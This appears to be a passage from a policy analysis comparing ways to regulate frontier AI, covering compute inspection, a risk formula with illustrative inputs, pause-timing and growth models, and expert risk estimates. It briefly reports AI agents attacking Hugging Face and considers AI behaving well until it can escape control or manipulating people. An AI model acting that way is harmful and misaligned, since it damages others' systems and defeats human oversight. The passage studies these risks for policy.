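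How much inspection a treaty needs depends on where it sets the computing limit. At 10^15 operations a second each, 1,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations in just under four months. With cooling and other equipment, they might use about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 1,200 American homes. A satellite could easily miss a site that small, so a treaty with a limit of 10^25 would have to track nearly every advanced chip. A limit of 10^27 would be much easier to enforce, since reaching it in the same time would take 100,000 chips and about 140 megawatts.

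The first gap is the chips that companies have already sold, including some that smugglers have moved across borders. The second is China's own chip industry, because foreign inspectors would need access to its factories to keep a full count. Research is the hardest gap to close, because recursive self-improvement would run partly on computers that use finished models instead of training new ones, and from outside this can look like answering customers' questions. Inspectors might have to read internal research records, which would make both governments worry about spying.

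Chips are harder to police than enriched uranium because they have millions of harmless uses. But they are much easier to count than copies of software. They also wear out, so a country that cheated would eventually need new ones.

| Option | What the United States would have to do | What China would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| American ban | Pass it over a likely veto, or wait for another president | Nothing at first; later, adopt a similar ban or fall too far behind to matter |
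| British ban | Nothing at first; later, join the coalition Britain wants to lead | The same |
| Coordinated pacing | Let or make its companies slow down together | Accept a comparable limit that others can check |
| Manchester Compact | Accept international guardrails that Trump has rejected | Report incidents and let independent experts assess its developers |
| US–China dialogue | Share news of serious incidents promptly | The same |
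| Treaty with inspections | Open data centres, including some that hold military or commercial secrets | Open its data centres and chip factories, and account for smuggled chips |

The two countries could test inspection methods before they agreed on any limit. Each could offer one data centre, run a secret mixture of permitted and forbidden training on it, and see whether the other's inspectors could tell them apart. If the inspectors succeeded, the governments would lose a common excuse for not negotiating. Otherwise, both would know not to rely on a treaty yet.

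## Which approach lowers existential risk most?

A rule lowers existential risk only if it reduces the danger from the developers it covers by more than it adds by moving AI development elsewhere. Nobody can measure either amount yet, but a short formula shows what each side has to assume and which assumptions matter most.

### A formula for comparing rules

Net reduction in risk = *p* × *s* × *e* − *l*

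- *p* is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if the law stays as it is.
- *s* is the share of that risk that comes from developers the rule covers.
- *e* is the fraction of their share that the rule removes.
- *l* is the risk that leakage adds, in percentage points.

Suppose *p* is 10%, *s* is 0.7 and *e* is 0.2. The rule then removes 1.4 percentage points of risk. If leakage adds 0.5 points, the total risk falls from 10% to 9.1%. If leakage adds 2 points, the total rises to 10.6%.

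In this example, developers outside the rule's reach account for 3 points of risk at the start. Leakage cancels the benefit only if the risk they pose grows by nearly half. That could happen if the rule let reckless developers catch up, but it is less likely if they were already working as fast as they could.

*e* depends on whether a regulator examines the dangerous model, the test reveals the danger, and someone stops the model in time. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, *e* is their product, 0.2. A disclosure law can do fairly well on the first two steps and still achieve little, because it gives no official the power to stop the model.

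Developers could also respond to better safety techniques by taking more risks. A company that would have waited might launch once its system seemed safe enough for its own purposes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity, and concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

The table applies the formula to four policies, again with *p* at 10%. All the inputs are invented.

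| Policy | *s* | *e* | *l* (points) | Net reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Independent verification with halting power | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A ban in one country | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| A treaty with inspections | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6.15 |

The treaty lowers the risk most because it covers nearly every developer and allows little leakage. The effect of a ban in one country is the hardest to predict because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If leakage added 6 points instead of 4, the ban would increase the risk by 0.4 points.

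A campaigner also has to consider whether governments will adopt a policy. If verification with halting power has a 40% chance of becoming law and the treaty has a 5% chance, their expected gains are 0.36 and 0.31 points. If the treaty's chance is 6% instead, it has the higher expected gain. Small differences in political judgement can therefore explain why people who agree about the danger campaign for different policies.

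### How much delay is a safer outcome worth?

Cutting existential risk by 0.9 percentage points would save, in expectation, about 74 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, roughly a tenth of all deaths, a rule that cut risk by this much would have to delay those benefits by about 12 years to cause as many deaths as it prevented.

The answer depends heavily on how much AI could improve medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence prevented nearly all of them, the same reduction in risk would justify a delay of only about 14 months.

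Counting future generations changes it even more. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered the people who could live if humanity settled other galaxies. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny part of the life they could support, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a reduction of 0.9 points would be worth a delay of more than 9 million years.

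The 12-year figure leaves out a good deal besides future people:

- It treats permanent disempowerment as if it killed everyone.
- It treats every death alike, although extinction would take decades from most people, while many of those whom AI saved might be old.
- It ignores other dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics, and the chance that officials would abuse the rule.
- It assumes that the rule delays all of AI's benefits. An order against one dangerous model could leave other models free to work on medicine.

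### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only living people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without it. If it goes well, their risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

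(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. But that limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to the average life. If it added only 20, the limit would fall to 33%.

A more realistic model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. The risk at launch starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The best delay is

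*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, it gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
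| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is worth little if safety work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait captures most of the benefit if that work succeeds quickly. A long delay makes sense when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses more slowly.

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. In his more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly towards that point, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

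Bostrom's findings favour a power to halt a finished AI model over a pause that starts years earlier. He also finds that tests are valuable because they let decision-makers launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, if they are willing and able to act on the results. A company racing a close competitor may not be willing or able to do that. Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, since it ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks the leader's advantage is only a few months. Some of the optimal pauses in his model are longer than that, so they would need cooperation or law.

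He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might exempt the military and push development there, or let chips and algorithms keep improving so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. An international pause might also become permanent. He says that rules allowing development once a system met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that the standards would be hard to specify.

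In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that its calculations assume away nearly all the moral and practical problems and have almost no relevance to policy. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view.

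Another gap in his models is that the 97% limit concerns only extinction, so people who survived under an AI they could never correct would count as a success if they lived long enough. Someone who values self-determination would accept much less risk. The best launch date also differs between people, since a dying patient has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old.

### Growth against extinction

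Economists have also asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) finds that the acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives and on whether AI also helps them live longer.

In one of his models, AI raises annual economic growth from 2% to 10%, but adopting it carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. He assumes that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

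| Risk aversion | AI makes people richer | AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, without limit. When it is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so a person who is already comfortable gains little from becoming vastly richer. Even infinite wealth would then justify an existential risk of only 7.1% when risk aversion is 2, or 2.6% when it is 3.

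This ceiling does not apply to longer lives, so they justify much more risk. In the lower two rows, a 10% chance of extinction would be far too high to accept for growth alone, but acceptable if AI doubled life expectancy. A supporter of light-touch regulation who accepts *p* = 10% therefore has a much better argument from medicine than from wealth.

Placing more weight on the future can strengthen either side. Jones considers a case with risk aversion of 3 and infinite wealth. He finds that if AI does not lengthen lives, the added weight cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI does lengthen lives, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from about 27% to 91%, because every later generation benefits too.

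Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, an error had caused the code to miss cases in which pausing was the best choice.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Counting extinction as worse, as many people do, would lower the acceptable risk. His figures are also for the risk that a planner acting for everyone would accept. A company that ignores harm to outsiders would accept more, so even his most permissive figures don't justify leaving the decision to developers.

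### Faster growth can justify slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. In its model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new one might have disastrous uses, and an industry that has switched might be unable to go back.

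Acemoglu and Lensman's "Regulating Transformative Technologies" finds that society should usually adopt a risky new technology slowly at first, then faster as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe. In the model, each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely. Industries where the technology could do the most damage should adopt it last.

Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. Suppose the new technology now produces 10% more than the old one, whose output is 1 unit a year and grows by 2% annually. Society discounts future output at 6%. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that the industry cannot escape, after which the new technology does damage equal to twice its output.

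If the new technology grows by 4% a year, the disaster would cost

1/(0.06 − 0.02) + 1.1/(0.06 − 0.04) = 80

The expected loss is 0.08 a year, less than the gain of 0.10, so the industry should switch. If the new technology grows by 5%, the second term doubles and the damage from a disaster would be 135. The expected loss is then 0.135, so the industry should wait. Faster growth favors waiting here because it makes the damage grow faster. In the full model, the effect can reverse in the early years because faster growth also widens the new technology's advantage.

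In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each industry could correct this. If governments cannot set such taxes, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports restrictions on connecting AI to weapons or power grids more directly than limits on training, because it is about using a technology, whereas a loss of control could begin inside a developer's laboratory. The model also assumes that society survives the disaster. A year without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety if an AI system can behave well until it is able to escape. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

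### Do modest laws lead to stronger ones?

A modest law could matter more for what it makes possible later than for the risk it removes directly, an idea Michael Dickens considers in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*. He wants an international ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe. He also supports weak rules, though he expects them to do little by themselves.

Dickens argues that early monitoring rules would make a later ban easier to enforce, because a government needs to know who has the chips and skills to build advanced AI. He adds that a standards body could work out what stronger rules should require, and that legislators who have passed one AI law might be more willing to pass another. He especially favors limits on chip exports, because they slow foreign developers and so reduce the competitive disadvantage of a domestic slowdown.

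On the other hand, legislators might decide that one law is enough. Campaigners might also spend time on a weak bill that they could have spent on a strong one, although they gave up little by publicly supporting California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act because neither bill had a stronger competitor.

Research on whether passing a weak law makes a stronger one more likely is inconclusive. Dickens points to a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of studies on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some studies found the opposite effect. Legislatures also differ from people answering requests in an experiment. Even when a strong law follows a weak one, growing public concern may have caused both.

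In the earlier example, disclosure cuts risk by 0.12 points and verification with halting power cuts it by 0.9. Passing a disclosure law first would therefore be a mistake if it reduced the chance of the stronger law by more than about 13 percentage points. If it raised that chance by the same amount, the disclosure law's total value would double.

The American record so far offers some evidence that weak laws lead to stronger ones and some that they prevent them. Illinois added audits less than a year after California adopted SB 53, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI asked California to broaden its law. But California passed SB 53 only after the governor had vetoed a stronger bill, and the original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding certain duties. A weak law is most likely to prevent a stronger one when it contains a preemption clause, which legislators can remove.

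### Seven regimes and three routes to harm

The best regime also depends on how the harm would happen. The table labels a judgement "evidence" if events or the text of a law directly support it, and "conjecture" if it rests on reasoning alone. No entry shows that a regime has lowered the chance of extinction, since nobody can observe that chance.

| Regime | Misuse | Loss of control | Gradual displacement |
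|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing law only | Small: lawsuits deter affordable harms, not the largest (conjecture) | Small and late: California sued months after the break-ins (evidence) | Very small: often nobody has broken a law (conjecture) |
| 2. Voluntary commitments | Some: companies have restricted or delayed dangerous models (evidence) | Some, but often late: OpenAI paused after failures (evidence) | Very small: one company cannot protect everyone's influence (conjecture) |
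| 3. Disclosure duties | Small: officials learn more but cannot stop a model (conjecture) | Small so far: SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack (evidence) | Very small: incident rules look for sudden harm (evidence) |
| 4. Independent verification | Moderate, if tests are good and someone acts on them (conjecture) | Moderate: reviewers found flaws in OpenAI's internal system (evidence that it finds flaws) | Small: reviewers examine developers, not society (conjecture) |
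| 5. Licensing or halting power | Large for models whose developers control access: the June order took two offline (evidence of power to stop access) | Moderate to large, if it covers internal use (conjecture) | Small, unless approval considers effects on society (conjecture) |
| 6. Limits on capabilities or pace | Moderate: defenders get more time (conjecture) | Large, if inspectors can enforce the limits and researchers use the time (conjecture) | Moderate: institutions get time to adapt (conjecture) |
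| 7. Prohibition | Moderate: existing models remain available (conjecture) | Largest if worldwide, possibly harmful if not (conjecture) | Moderate: AI below the limit could still replace people (conjecture) |

The strongest regimes have the least evidence behind them, because no government has tried them on frontier AI. A worldwide ban or limit that inspectors could enforce would probably do the most to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Among the measures one country could adopt now, verification combined with the power to halt is the most promising, because it lets someone find a danger and act on it before release.

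None of the regimes does much about gradual displacement unless it slows AI. Governments would also need other measures, such as those Kulveit and colleagues propose.

### How likely is an existential catastrophe?

Experts' estimates of *p* vary widely. The median estimate of existential disaster was 10% in a 2022 survey of AI experts cited in Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*. In a larger survey the following year, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

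Their answers were not entirely consistent. The median was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI, but 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely.

A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower estimates than the surveys. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave about 0.4%. These estimates are lower partly because they exclude outcomes in which humanity is disempowered but survives.

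Both groups in the tournament expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 or later, but AI systems did so in 2025. That error makes their forecasts of AI's speed less credible, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction. All these estimates also predate the break-ins of 2026, so the same people might answer differently now.

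Some individuals disagree more than the groups do. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. An average of such views may not be reliable.

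### Is the risk a distraction, or too speculative?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses three reasons sceptics commonly give for paying less attention to extinction.

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and lost privacy. It may also make AI companies look powerful and let their executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that such talk has crowded out other concerns. California's governor, for example, signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk. They accept some trade-offs, since money spent on removing bias from training data may do little against extinction. But incident reports, outside testing and whistleblower protection can help with both current harms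 and extinction risk.

Another argument is that AI is dangerous because people design it carelessly, believe exaggerated claims about it and use it maliciously. On this view, governments could reduce the risk by correcting these failings, without studying superintelligence. This is a good reason to regulate ordinary carelessness. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which mistakes matter most. The work of separate researchers could also combine to create a danger even if none of them was careless.

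The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous system. They can decline to build it, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the chances that come before a superintelligence exists than those that come after, when it might manipulate people or obtain resources without their help. This argument supports a power to halt dangerous systems more than it supports light-touch regulation, because a chance to intervene is useful only if someone notices the danger and has the authority to act. Developers can miss the danger, as OpenAI did when its own agents attacked Hugging Face.

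A more technical objection is that estimates of *p* are too poor to guide policy. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that forecasters have neither past extinctions nor a tested theory from which to calculate a rate. Forecasts also become less accurate as they reach further into the future. Some sceptics add that humanity has never gone extinct, so any estimate should start close to zero.

The last point is weak, because no one could observe a past extinction of their own species, and earlier generations had no advanced AI. The rest of the objection is sound. A government should not impose a ten-year halt because a survey's median was 10% instead of 2%. But a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide, and if it allows a company to continue, it is assuming that the risk is acceptable.

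Much of the choice between rules doesn't depend on *p*. If leakage adds a fixed fraction *k* of the original risk, the formula becomes *p* × (*s* × *e* − *k*). Whether the rule lowers risk then depends on *s*, *e* and *k*, and *p* affects only the size of the change. People with very different estimates of *p* can therefore agree that one rule is safer than another but disagree about how much delay or money it is worth.

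### Which choices make sense if the risk is very small?

If *p* is 0.1% and leakage is proportionally smaller too, verification with halting power cuts the risk by 0.009 percentage points. That would still save about 740,000 lives in expectation, but if AI would avert 6 million deaths a year, it would justify only about six weeks of delay. If *p* is one in a million, it would justify about an hour of delay.

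Whether it matters that regulation moves AI development elsewhere also depends on why someone thinks existential risk is low. If they think AI cannot become dangerous enough, the move is harmless. But if they think the risk is low because the leading American companies are unusually careful, the move could easily do more harm than good.

If *p* is 0.1%, long bans and compulsory waits of many months are hard to justify by extinction risk alone. A test that takes a few days can still make sense, and so can letting officials halt a model, if they do so only on strong evidence. Neither delays most models by much, and testing would also help people learn whether *p* is larger than they thought.

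If the existential risk is one in a million, rules must be justified almost entirely by their other benefits. Incident reporting, secure software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would still be worthwhile, because hackers and pathogens can do great damage without threatening humanity's survival. Even someone who rejects every extinction scenario could want a company to report that its model had broken into a hospital's computers, just as a chemical plant has to report a leak.
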